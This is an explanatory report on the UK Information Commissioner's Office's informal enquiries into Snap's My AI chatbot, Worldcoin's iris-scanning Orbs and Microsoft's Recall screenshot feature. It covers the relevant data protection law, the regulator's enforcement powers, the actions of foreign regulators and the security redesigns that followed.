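# The UK Information Commissioner's Office's enquiries into Microsoft Recall, Worldcoin and other consumer AI products

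## What an ICO enquiry is and what the law requires before a launch

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulated data protection and freedom of information in the United Kingdom until September 2026, when a successor body took over its work. From 2023, it responded to several new consumer technologies by announcing that it was "making enquiries" of the company behind them. The two best-known cases are Worldcoin, whose iris scanners opened to the public in July 2023, and Recall, a Windows feature announced by Microsoft in May 2024 that takes frequent screenshots and makes them searchable with AI. Such an enquiry is an informal request for information. No statute sets out a procedure for it, and it need not end in a published finding.

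Enquiries fill a gap in the law. A company must assess the risks of a new product before launch, but in most cases it doesn't have to show anyone the assessment.

### The regulator in 2026

The ICO was legally a "corporation sole", an office held by one person. The Information Commissioner held every power, and staff acted under delegated authority. John Edwards, the commissioner at the time of the Worldcoin and Recall enquiries, stepped back at the end of February 2026 during an independent investigation of his conduct at work. He resigned on 19 June, after the investigation had concluded that there was a case to answer (ICO, 2026). Lisa Nandy, the minister now responsible for the regulator, told Parliament that the investigation had upheld multiple allegations against him (Nandy, 2026, *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*). Paul Arnold, a deputy commissioner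 and the ICO's chief executive, took on the commissioner's responsibilities.

Parliament had already decided, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to replace the office. On 30 September 2026 the ICO's functions passed to the Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members take decisions collectively. The regulator's role and powers did not change, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), so descriptions of the ICO's powers also apply to the Commission. Recruitment of a chair was still under way at the end of September, and in late November the Commission had seven non-executive members and Arnold as interim chief executive.

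### Duties before a launch

The UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, applies together with the Data Protection Act 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Three articles of the UK GDPR matter before a company releases a risky product.

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must build safeguards into a product while deciding how it will work, and keep them in place once it is running. The default settings must limit the use of personal data to what is necessary for each purpose. This duty applies to every product, risky or not, and doesn't require contact with the regulator.

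Article 35 adds a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people, particularly if it uses new technology. Some kinds of processing always need one, among them large-scale use of special category data, the sensitive types to which the law gives extra protection. Health data is one example, and so is biometric data, such as an iris code, when a company uses it to identify someone. The text of the law, under the heading *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, prescribes the minimum contents:

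- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures that the controller envisages to address those risks.

The controller weighs both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a small chance of serious harm can count as high risk, as the ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* explains. If the risk later changes, the controller must review whether its processing still matches the assessment.

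As the ICO reads it, Article 36 then requires prior consultation only if the residual risk, meaning what remains after safeguards, is still high. A controller that cannot reduce the risk enough must submit its DPIA to the ICO and wait for a response. The article's wording, which refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", could be read more broadly to cover any product that needs safeguards.

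The ICO aims to decide within 10 days whether to accept a submission. It has eight weeks from receipt to give written advice, which it can extend to 14 in complex cases. It can pause this period while it waits for further information. The ICO may let the processing proceed, advise more safeguards, issue a formal warning, or limit or ban the processing. The company can appeal to a tribunal against a ban, but can challenge a warning only through judicial review.

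UK law therefore does not generally require a company to get the ICO's approval for a product. Article 35 does not require a controller to publish its DPIA or file it with the ICO. The company rates the risk itself, and if it rates the residual risk as medium, it can launch without telling the ICO.

Companies can seek advice from the ICO through two voluntary services, neither of which exempts them from the law. In the Regulatory Sandbox, ICO staff work for a period with selected organisations that are developing new uses of personal data. The Innovation Advice Service answers particular questions. The ICO says organisations working on AI and biometrics have used its innovation services. It has also proposed time-limited relief from specific rules for firms testing new ideas in the Sandbox. It has funding to design this scheme, but the law firm Slaughter and May points out that real-world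 testing would need new legislation.

### Enquiries, investigations and formal powers

The ICO's draft *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance*, which went out for consultation in October 2025, gives the clearest statement of where an enquiry ends and an investigation begins. An investigation opens when the ICO sends the company a case opening letter naming the legal obligations it suspects the company of breaching. "Informal enquiries" that come before such a letter, or that form part of the ICO's policy work, are not investigations. The draft came after the Worldcoin and Recall enquiries, but the ICO followed the same sequence with Snap in 2023.

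The ICO generally announces an investigation on its website. If it gathers information and then decides to do nothing more, it does not usually announce that, although it may do so where there is media speculation. When it settles a concern without an investigation, it generally does not decide whether the company broke the law. It may instead accept assurances, which it expects to receive in writing, signed by someone senior, and to publish.

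In rising order of force, the regulator's main options are these:

| Measure | What the ICO does | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Informs people about a product or practice | Publicity only |
| Informal enquiry | Asks for information, usually in writing, sometimes at a meeting | A general duty to cooperate |
| Information notice | Demands information or documents | A court order or a fine; a knowingly or recklessly false answer is a crime |
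| Assessment notice | Enters premises, inspects documents and equipment, observes processing | A court warrant or a fine |
| Enforcement notice | Orders a company to change its processing or stop it | A fine |
| Penalty notice | Imposes a fine | Recovery of the debt, subject to appeal |

The ICO can issue warnings about planned processing and reprimands for past breaches, which are steps between gathering information and issuing an enforcement notice. It need not take the steps in order, and it can send an information notice or an assessment notice without opening an investigation. The recipient of an information notice normally has at least 28 days to reply, though in urgent cases the ICO can cut this to 24 hours. The ICO can also use an information notice to find out whether someone's processing is purely personal or household activity, which falls outside the UK GDPR.

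Fines have two ceilings. The higher is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, for breaches of the basic principles of data protection and of people's rights. The lower is £8.7 million or 2%, again whichever is greater, for failures under Articles 25, 35 and 36. Failing to comply with an information notice falls under the higher ceiling, so a company can in principle be fined more for withholding its DPIA from the ICO than for writing a bad one.

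The 2025 Act strengthened the ICO's powers in the middle of this range. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Inside the ICO's new enforcement toolkit* (2026), the ICO can now demand documents as well as information, require a company to obtain a report from an approved person, and issue interview notices, which compel individuals to attend and answer questions. The Act also brings the ICO's powers under the rules on electronic communications broadly into line with those under data protection law (ICO, 2025). The main data protection changes took effect in early 2026, and according to the ICO all the Act's provisions on data protection and electronic communications are now in force. The ICO had none of these new powers when it questioned Worldcoin and Microsoft.

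### The formal route: Snap's My AI

My AI, a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, went through nearly every stage of an ICO enquiry short of a final order. It runs on OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, began to consider such a feature in January 2023, dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) 24 February and released the chatbot to paying subscribers three days later. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 35% of its average daily UK users in the weeks before the general release.

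The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) shows that Snap handed over its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for My AI only after a formal demand. Snap asked for a meeting in March 2023 and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after My AI had become available to all UK users. The ICO then asked informally for Snap's answers to eight questions it had published for developers of generative AI. In May it asked, again informally, for the DPIA. Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". On 19 May the ICO sent an information notice. Snap produced one version a week later and redacted copies of three earlier versions on 31 May. It provided unredacted copies on 5 June, after the ICO had insisted. On 23 June the ICO told Snap that it was under investigation and served a second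 notice.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and gives the company a chance to respond. In the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), Edwards spoke of "a worrying failure by Snap" to identify and assess the privacy risks. His proposed order would have made Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a revised DPIA complied with Article 35. This would have amounted to requiring approval for a product already on the market, although the law does not require approval before launch.

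The provisional findings covered each of the required contents of a DPIA, and Snap responded with a fifth version, which it submitted on 22 November. The earlier versions had not properly explained how Snap used personal data for advertising or how long it kept each category. In the fifth, Snap traced the data step by step through its own systems, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, and gave retention periods, such as 180 days for the metadata attached to users' queries. In assessing necessity and proportionality, Snap also considered for the first time how what people disclose to a generative chatbot might differ from what they disclose to a search function.

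Snap's earlier risk assessment was a table of one-word ratings without reasons. Its fifth data protection impact assessment (DPIA) analysed seven risks, recorded the alternative safeguards that Snap had rejected, and worked through the 15 standards of the ICO's code on children's data. The first two versions had described the risks as "compounded" for teenagers but offered no measures specific to them. The fifth listed several, including passing a user's age range to OpenAI so that answers would suit their age, and letting parents see whether their child was using the My AI chatbot. Snap later let parents switch it off. Snap had also moved a warning against sharing sensitive information from the notice shown to new users to a support page, without explaining why in its DPIA. It revised that notice in December.

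The ICO signed its decision on 21 May 2024 and published it on 19 June. It found that the fifth DPIA complied with Article 35 and that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It did not examine whether Snap had a lawful basis for its processing, and it did not endorse Snap's view that users would be "more tentative" with a chatbot than with older query-based services. It made no final finding on whether the four earlier DPIAs had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. The process had taken thirteen months from the first informal request.

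The ICO also dropped the allegation under Article 36, though the evidence for doing so was weaker. All four early DPIAs rated the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as "accepted", which on the ICO's own reading should have led to prior consultation. Snap said that this was a clerical error and that its staff had judged the risk to be medium, and a senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The ICO remarked that such an important error had gone uncorrected four times in a process that Snap called rigorous. It nevertheless accepted the explanation and relied on Snap's internal conclusion rather than the one recorded in the DPIAs.

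## Worldcoin: questions asked after the iris scanners had opened

Worldcoin, a combined identity system and cryptocurrency, opened to the public on 24 July 2023. Sam Altman, who also ran ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, co-founded the project, and a firm called Tools for Humanity was its main developer. Worldcoin let people prove online that they were human and had signed up only once, without giving a name. They first had to have their eyes scanned by a device called the Orb.

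City AM's *Worldcoin falls under scrutiny of UK data watchdog* reports that the UK had three Orbs at launch, all in London. A photographer for Reuters' *'Verified human'* (2023) found one at a sign-up site in Shoreditch, east London. Turnout was modest. One early visitor, a 28-year-old student, told City AM he was there "because it's free crypto", though he also liked what the project was trying to do.

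### From the eye to the token

The fullest technical description comes from Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, BayLDA (2025), which led the European investigation because the project's only EU subsidiary was there. A user installed the World App, agreed to the processing of biometric data, confirmed that they were at least 18 and held a QR code in front of the Orb. The Orb checked that it was facing a real person, not someone wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern. It then photographed the eyes and converted the images into an iris code, a string of ones and zeros representing the iris pattern. The conversion deliberately discards some detail so that scans of the same eye from slightly different angles give similar codes.

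The Orb sent the code to Worldcoin's servers, where software counted the positions at which it differed from each stored code. If the new code was close enough to an old one, the system treated the person as already registered and turned them away. Otherwise it kept the code and entered a public key, which the user's phone had generated, on a blockchain. That key was the World ID. The matching private key stayed on the phone and let the user prove to a website that they were one of the verified people without revealing which one, although Worldcoin received their IP address each time.

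The Block's *UK data protection regulator looking into Sam Altman's Worldcoin* (2023) reported that people who registered also received a starting grant of 25 Worldcoin tokens, with more to follow at intervals. At the next day's price of $2.13, the starting grant was worth about $53. The Orb deleted its photographs unless the user agreed to let the company keep them, but the iris code remained on the servers.

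### The ICO's statement

The ICO gave its statement to the press on 25 July, one day after the launch, and published it on 31 July. Clyde & Co's *ICO turns its attention to Worldcoin crypto project launched by ChatGPT creator* (2023) gives the later date. The statement mostly restated the law and mentioned Worldcoin only in its last sentence, where the ICO said that it had noted the UK launch and "will be making enquiries".

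The ICO began by saying that organisations must complete a DPIA before starting high-risk processing, and gave "special category biometric data" as its example. Worldcoin's business involved such data, but the ICO did not allege that the company had skipped the assessment. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Joins Scrutiny of WorldCoin* (2023), a law firm's briefing, reports that the company confirmed it had prepared one with outside lawyers. BayLDA asked for the DPIA in April 2023, before Worldcoin was operating in Germany, and received a version dated 21 March that covered the field-testing phase. The company later revised it several times. BayLDA left for a separate decision whether the DPIA was good enough when public scanning began.

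The ICO also said that organisations must consult it about high risks they cannot reduce. City AM understood that Worldcoin had not informed or engaged with UK authorities about its plans. If so, this was a breach only if a high risk remained after safeguards, which the company always denied. BayLDA considered the risks much more serious. Until May 2024, Worldcoin stored the iris codes as plain text in a central database, with protections like those online shops use for addresses and order histories. BayLDA considered these inadequate for biometric data, because people cannot change their irises if their codes leak.

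The statement's third requirement was a clear lawful basis. In its consent form, Worldcoin asked for consent to create the iris code and check it against the database, but relied on "legitimate interests" to store the code and check later applicants against it. That basis allows processing without consent if the person's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's interests. Special category data also needs a further justification. BayLDA concluded that only explicit consent could provide it here, but nobody had given that consent for storage.

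The Worldcoin Foundation, the Cayman Islands body that was the data controller, answered that iris codes were not personal data. It said it wanted to know only that someone was a new human user, not who they were. BayLDA replied that distinguishing one person from everyone else is identification, even without a name. It cited European guidelines, which give the example of a shop that recognises returning customers by their faces to show them tailored advertising, without learning their names. The UK GDPR defines biometric data in the same words as the EU GDPR, so the same dispute could arise in Britain.

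### Paying for consent that users could not take back

Worldcoin had difficulty meeting either part of the ICO's last requirement, that consent be "freely given and capable of being withdrawn without detriment".

A reward does not automatically make consent invalid, but it raises the question of whether people are agreeing to the processing or simply taking the money. Several of the Londoners who spoke to City AM admitted that they barely understood the technology. Kenyan regulators said of a similar grant that consent in exchange for money "borders on inducement", according to *Certificate of Urgency*, a court filing by the advocate Ochiel J. Dudley (2023). BayLDA thought that the reward, combined with permanent storage and no means of deletion, gave the impression that the Foundation wished to buy the codes, but it did not finally decide whether users' consent to the scan itself was valid.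 The Foundation replied that the whole project was voluntary. Its terms of use also treated the tokens as a gift from an affiliated company, which had no obligation to pay them, but this probably mattered little to people who came for the advertised grant.

Withdrawing consent was the harder problem, because World ID worked only if nobody could register twice, so the system had to keep a record of everyone who registered. The World App listed the iris code as data that the user could not delete. According to BayLDA, users could in practice withdraw consent only between ticking the box in the app and standing in front of the Orb, a period of a few minutes to a few days. After that, the Foundation intended to keep the code for as long as the project lasted.

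The company kept iris codes because someone who could delete theirs and register again might collect a second grant, or return to a website that had blocked their first World ID. BayLDA accepted both concerns as legitimate but thought that less intrusive measures would address them. Temporary storage would make repeat claims unattractive when a token was worth about $2. Before deleting a code, the Foundation could ask the connected websites whether they had blocked its owner, and keep it only if one had. The Foundation objected that making storage depend on consent would defeat the purpose of the system. By that account, the product could not offer the kind of withdrawal that the ICO had described.

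In its more general public reply to the ICO in July 2023, the company told The Block that it complied fully with all laws on biometric data, including the GDPR, and that BayLDA supervised it in the EU. Its website promised that it never collected biometric data without explicit consent and would never sell it. None of these statements addressed withdrawal after registration. Bavarian supervision also could not replace the ICO's, because the UK had left the EU arrangement under which one national authority takes the lead for all.

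### The enquiry in two FOI responses

Almost everything known about the enquiry comes from the ICO's answers to two requests under the Freedom of Information Act. On 31 July 2023, the day the statement appeared on the ICO's website, a member of the public asked whether the regulator had requested Worldcoin's DPIA and whether the company had a lawful basis. The requester added that the ICO was "just too slow to act".

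The ICO replied on 4 August that it could neither confirm nor deny holding the information. It said its enquiries were at an early stage, and it relied on an exemption that protects a public authority's investigations into whether someone has broken the law. It argued that the need for secrecy outweighed the public interest in disclosure because Worldcoin might become reluctant to cooperate if the state of the enquiry became known, other companies might hesitate to engage with the ICO in future, and staff needed to work without distraction. The ICO also wanted to answer all such requests in the same way, because if it answered only when the answer was harmless, people could draw conclusions from its refusals.

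The argument about cooperation has some force in an informal enquiry, which depends largely on the company's willingness to answer. It is a weaker reason for the ICO to withhold whether it has asked for a DPIA, because that is the obvious document to request after a statement that opens with the duty to write one. In the Snap case, the ICO published the dates of its requests for the DPIA and the company's refusals, but only at the end of a formal investigation.

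A second requester asked on 12 June 2024 what had come of the enquiries. The ICO was more open this time, confirming on 4 July that it had made enquiries of Worldcoin, which were still going on, and that it had reached no conclusions. It also held information that Worldcoin had provided. The ICO wrote that the requester could ask for a copy in a new request, though it might refuse under one of the Act's exemptions.

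After more than eleven months, the ICO had obtained some material from the company but had given no view on it. It is unclear from the response whether that material included the DPIA, or whether Worldcoin supplied it voluntarily or under an information notice. The ICO appears not to have published an outcome since. It usually says nothing about enquiries that lead to no action, so it may have closed this one or left it open. It is also unclear when the 2023 London sites closed.

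### What the company changed

While the ICO's enquiry was running, Worldcoin changed both how it stored iris codes and whether users could delete them. The storage change followed pressure from BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority. BayLDA wrote to the company on 23 December 2023 to say that its protection of the codes was inadequate, and sent the Foundation a draft decision on 30 April 2024. The Foundation replaced the plain-text database on 15 May, or on 8 May according to one of its later letters. BayLDA treated the new system as evidence that the company was taking its criticism seriously. The Foundation said it had erased the old codes voluntarily, with no legal duty to do so.

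Under the new system, software splits each iris code into two "shares" that look like random numbers, and two companies hold one share each. When a new user arrives, each company compares the new code with its shares, and the two partial results together show whether the person has registered before. Neither share reveals the code by itself, but anyone who combines them can rebuild it. Both companies took instructions from the Foundation and stored their shares with the same cloud provider, Amazon. BayLDA therefore rejected the claim that splitting the codes had made them anonymous.

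Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, ordered Worldcoin to stop on 6 March 2024. The company then announced age checks and a way to delete the iris code, according to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024). The timing suggests that the Spanish order was the immediate prompt, although BayLDA had made deletion a main subject of its investigation months earlier. By the company's own dates, users could delete their codes only from 2 April to 8 May. Once it had turned the codes into shares, the Foundation argued that no personal data remained and that it had no duty to delete anything.

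No published document appears to connect any of these changes to the ICO.

### What other authorities ordered

Several authorities and courts abroad went further than asking questions.

| Place | Date | Order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2023 and May 2025 | The government suspended new data collection; the High Court later ordered deletion | The regulator confirmed deletion in January 2026 |
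| Spain | 6 March 2024 | Stop collecting and processing data, and block data already held, for up to three months | The company promised to stay out until the end of 2024 or a final Bavarian decision |
| Portugal | 25 March 2024 | Stop collecting iris, eye and face data for 90 days | The company described its halt as temporary |
| Bavaria | December 2024 | Delete stored codes and shares, let users demand deletion, and obtain explicit consent for storage | The company said that it would appeal |

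Spain's regulator, the AEPD, acted on complaints about poor information, the scanning of minors and being unable to withdraw consent (*The Agency orders a precautionary measure*, 2024). Its order, *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional*, described large-scale processing that especially affected minors, at many sites around the country. The AEPD used an emergency power in the GDPR that lets a national authority act for up to three months even when another country's authority is in the lead. Spain's National Court upheld the measure. The Portuguese regulator also cited reports about minors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued CNPD order requiring Worldcoin to suspend its collection and processing* (2024).

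Bavaria's was the only European order to rest on a full legal analysis. BayLDA reprimanded the Foundation for the plain-text storage and ordered it to stop comparing new users with stored data until it had corrected its handling of consent and deletion. It backed the main orders with penalty payments of €50,000 each and left open a separate fine. The orders cover codes collected in the context of the Bavarian subsidiary's activities, wherever the users live, so they may extend to Londoners scanned in 2023. However, the deadlines start only once the decision is final, and BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024) reported that the company planned to appeal.

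Kenya's case came closest to the ICO's list of requirements. The groups that went to court in August 2023 argued that Worldcoin had carried out no DPIA, or an inadequate one, and had used tokens to induce consent. Kenya's Data Protection Act, unlike UK law, requires a controller to submit the assessment to the regulator at least 60 days before high-risk processing starts, as Dudley told the court. In May 2025 the High Court held that the data collection had been unlawful, citing the lack of a proper assessment and concerns about coerced consent, as Nairobi Law Monthly (2026) reported. The court ordered the data to be deleted under the regulator's supervision.

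### The return to London

The project, by then renamed World, reopened in London on 12 June 2025. It planned to expand to Manchester, Birmingham, Cardiff, Belfast and Glasgow, according to Biometric Update's *World enters UK market with deployment of biometric Orbs in London*. Fortune (2025) reported that it later planned to put self-service Orbs in large shops. 4NI's *Worldcoin's Orb Devices Arrive On UK Streets* (2025) reported that by 1 August Orbs were appearing in all six cities, and that people who agreed to a scan still received tokens.

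This time, the company's chief legal officer, Damien Kieran, said it had been in contact with UK regulators while preparing the launch, SC Media reported. Adrian Ludwig, its chief architect, said it had discussed the system with various regulators, including the ICO, and that it had been a long time since one had asked a question the company could not answer. Neither statement amounts to a claim that the ICO had approved the Orb or finished its enquiry.

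The service still covers the UK. Tools for Humanity (2026) names its Munich subsidiary as the controller for UK users in its privacy policy of 25 July 2026, and these users can complain to their own regulator or to BayLDA. The Orb now sends the photographs and the iris code to the user's phone and deletes its own copies. Several independent parties, including universities, receive shares of the code, and the company says the shares are anonymous.

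That arrangement addresses one of BayLDA's objections to the 2024 system, in which both holders of the shares followed the Foundation's instructions. BayLDA had accepted that the position might differ if an independent body held some of the shares on its own authority. But it had also decided that shares are personal data as long as their purpose is to tell one person from another, and the new system still uses them for that.

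## Microsoft Recall: questions asked between announcement and release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. Two days later the ICO was asking the company about it, four weeks before the first computers able to run it were due to reach customers. The ICO had spoken about Worldcoin a day after public scanning began, but Microsoft could still change Recall before anyone bought it, and the company made considerable changes.

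### Recall as announced

Recall would let people find something they had once seen on their screen by typing a description of it. It was to run only on Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computer with a chip for running AI models. Microsoft planned to release Recall as a preview with the first of these machines on 18 June, according to its *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*.

Microsoft explained on a support page from the same period that Recall took a picture of the screen, called a snapshot, every five seconds if the content differed from the previous snapshot. Software on the PC then extracted the text by optical character recognition and analysed the images, which made both searchable. A search for "goat cheese pizza" would return the screens that matched, followed by looser matches such as lasagna. An eight-hour working day could produce at most 5,760 snapshots, though the real number would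 be lower because an unchanged screen produced no new ones. By default, Recall could fill 25 GB on a PC with 256 GB of storage, or 150 GB on one with 1 TB or more, before it deleted the oldest snapshots.

The snapshots stayed on the PC, and Microsoft said it had no access to them. But Recall was on by default. As Meyer reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* (2024), a buyer who did not click through to the Recall settings during set-up automatically authorised Recall to save snapshots. Users could exclude particular apps and websites, and Recall did not save private browsing in supported browsers, but it did save passwords and account numbers shown on the screen.

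### The statement of 22 May

An ICO spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* that companies must "rigorously assess and mitigate risks to peoples' rights and freedoms" before bringing a product to market. The ICO was making enquiries "to understand the safeguards in place to protect user privacy".

The first sentence restated the duty behind the DPIA. In the second, the ICO asked only about users and did not mention the other people whose messages, faces and documents would appear on users' screens. Daniel Tozer, a data protection lawyer at Keystone Law, did raise them in the same article, asking how consent would work for someone on a video call. The ICO does not appear to have published the detailed questions it put to Microsoft.

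Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, also contacted the company about Recall the same morning, the commission's spokesman told Meyer. The commission applies almost the same law as the ICO.

Microsoft replied publicly that Recall was optional and that an intruder would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in before seeing any snapshots.

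### What Microsoft changed before release

Security researchers disproved the claim about physical access within weeks. The original version stored its database of screenshots unencrypted on the disk, where any program on the PC could read it without special permission, according to *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, a later summary by the news site The BL:UF. Alexander Hagenah, a researcher in Zürich, broke into the database with a tool he called TotalRecall. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, tried ordinary data-stealing malware, which copied Recall data off the machine before Microsoft's antivirus software caught it. Microsoft had described the snapshots as encrypted, which could also be true if it meant encryption of the whole disk. That protects a stolen laptop but not one whose owner has signed in.

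On 7 June, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced three changes. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs them in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and prove that they were present before viewing or searching their snapshots. The PC would decrypt snapshots only after that check. Microsoft added that it had now encrypted the search index, which in effect confirmed part of what the researchers had found.

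Six days later Microsoft postponed the release. Recall would go first, "in the coming weeks", to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows. GeekWire later reported a new date of October, but that release was also delayed.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), published on 27 September, described a much deeper redesign. Each snapshot now had its own encryption key, protected by a security chip and tied to the user's Windows Hello identity. Recall decrypted and searched snapshots in an "enclave", an area of memory isolated even from the core of Windows and from administrators. When a user signed in and searched, only the results left the enclave, and the authorisation expired after a time.

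The same post described a filter, on by default, meant to reduce how often Recall stored passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. It used technology from Purview, a Microsoft product that companies use to detect confidential data. Users could also remove Recall from Windows.

Microsoft said that its security team had spent months reviewing and attacking the design, and that an outside firm had done a separate review and penetration test. It did not name the firm or give the results. It had also completed a "Responsible AI Impact Assessment", its own procedure, which covered privacy and security among six principles. The company did not say in the post whether it had also written a DPIA.

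Microsoft released Recall for testing on 22 November 2024 for PCs with Snapdragon processors and on 6 December for those with AMD and Intel processors. *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (Microsoft, 2024) adds that the company had removed Recall by default from PCs managed by an employer or school. The wider release began on 25 April 2025 and was spread over about a month, though Microsoft still called the feature a preview. Users in the European Economic Area had to wait until later in the year, according to *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (Microsoft, 2025), which gives no reason. UK users did not have to wait, so the ICO's questions evidently did not delay the British release.

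The sign-in requirement only partly protected users from people close to them. Eva Galperin, a cybersecurity expert, had responded to the original design by suggesting that Microsoft did not understand how domestic abuse works. Set-up now required a face or fingerprint, but a PIN was enough to open Recall afterwards. That PIN is often the one that unlocks the PC, and members of a household may share it, as Jackson pointed out in *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash* (2025).

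### Tests of the new safeguards

The journalist Avram Piltch tested the sensitive-data filter twice. In December 2024, for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, he entered financial and personal details in several apps and websites. The filter worked on two shopping sites and failed elsewhere. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Recall offers a sensitive information filter*, it failed even on a web page he built with a box marked "enter your credit card number below".

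In August 2025 he tried again for The Register, on a Lenovo laptop. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025) reports better results, with the filter excluding financial data, some passwords and most Social Security numbers. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* reports that the filter usually worked when words such as "password" were visible, which suggests that it depends heavily on labels. On a bank's website, Recall skipped the account number but saved the balance and the list of deposits. This was a gap in privacy, though Microsoft had promised to filter only passwords, ID numbers and card numbers.

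BGR's *Reports Suggest Microsoft Recall Can Still Screenshot Credit Card Numbers And More* notes that Piltch was trying to make the filter fail. His tests show that the filter can miss sensitive data, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

In March 2026, Hagenah reported a new weakness in Recall to Microsoft. He published a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded in April, after the company had closed the case. The tool waits until the user has signed in to Recall, then injects itself into the program that displays the results and copies the screenshots and text from there. Hagenah said this does not break the encryption. The BL:UF reports that the tool needs no administrator rights and that Beaumont confirmed it set off no antivirus alerts.

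David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, answered that this was not a bypass of a security boundary, because the access was "consistent with intended protections". In its 2024 description, Microsoft had classed the display program as untrusted, but it had also said that the time limit on each authorisation restricts malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. Recall's data is still harder to steal than it was in the first version, when a thief could take it without any Windows Hello check.

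Early in 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft thought Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to rework it. In July, Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still described the feature as an opt-in preview. By October the company was testing a separate app, Context Vault, to which users must add material themselves. The app takes no automatic screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*.

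### How much the ICO caused

Sixteen days passed between the ICO's statement and Microsoft's first changes. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Relaunches Controversial AI Snapshot Tool* describes the June improvements as "following scrutiny" from the UK regulator, which may mean only that they came afterwards. In the same weeks, researchers demonstrated attacks on Recall, the press repeated the phrase "privacy nightmare", and the Irish regulator asked its own questions.

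Microsoft did not mention a regulator in its June, September or November posts. In June it cited customer feedback and its company-wide security programme, which it had already made its top priority on 3 May, before it announced Recall. In November it thanked researchers and "the security community". The omission is weak evidence that the ICO had no influence, since a company has little reason to advertise pressure from a regulator.

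If either regulator influenced the June changes, it most likely influenced the decision to make Recall opt-in, although plenty of Windows users had also objected to the default setting. Making Recall opt-in would matter even if the storage were perfectly secure. European regulators have generally held that a company cannot claim consent from someone it has opted in automatically, as Meyer noted on the day of the ICO's statement. By contrast, encrypting the index, requiring a fresh sign-in and moving decryption into an enclave all address the attacks that Hagenah and Beaumont demonstrated. The filter addresses complaints about passwords and card numbers, which were common in the early coverage.

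Kleinman's *Microsoft re-launches ‘privacy nightmare’ AI screenshot tool* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the ICO said it knew of several changes to the product and would keep assessing Recall in the run-up to its release. The ICO did not say that it had asked for any of these changes.

The ICO was more specific when Recall was released in April 2025. It told the BBC (*Microsoft rolls out AI screenshot tool dubbed 'privacy nightmare'*, 2025) that it had expected Microsoft to improve transparency for users and to use personal data only for its original purpose. It added that it does not approve products in advance. Those two expectations are the clearest public evidence of what the ICO wanted, and neither concerns encryption. Microsoft had already partly met the second in June 2024, when it said that it would not use snapshots to train the AI on Copilot+ PCs.

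The ICO did not claim credit until 22 January 2026, when it wrote in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its engagement "has led to changes" in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. It did not name Recall or say what Microsoft had changed. It described two kinds of result: better transparency and security, and a halt to data processing until companies could meet their legal obligations. The first fits Recall, while the second better fits LinkedIn and Meta, which had paused the use of some personal data for AI training.

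On the same page, the ICO said that an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and that "these users will benefit" from the changes. That figure covers AI users in general, and Recall's audience is much smaller. The BL:UF attributes to GeekWire an estimate that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, and the owners of those PCs must choose to turn it on. Neither Microsoft nor the ICO appears to have published the number of Recall users in the UK.

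Correspondence between the ICO and Microsoft could settle how much the regulator influenced the changes to Recall. In June 2025 someone made a freedom of information request (IC-381877-C3Z7) for the enquiries the ICO had made with Microsoft about Recall. The ICO lists the request in a single line, and the text of its reply does not appear to be public. There also appears to be no closing statement on the enquiry. On the available evidence, the ICO probably added to the pressure for an opt-in and a clearer set-up screen, and had little to do with the encryption.

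### Who is responsible for data that stays on the PC

Microsoft never receives the snapshots that Recall takes, whereas Snap's chatbot sent users' messages to company servers and Worldcoin kept iris codes in a central database. This raises a legal problem that the other two cases did not, because data protection duties fall mainly on the controller and it is not obvious who the controller is for Recall.

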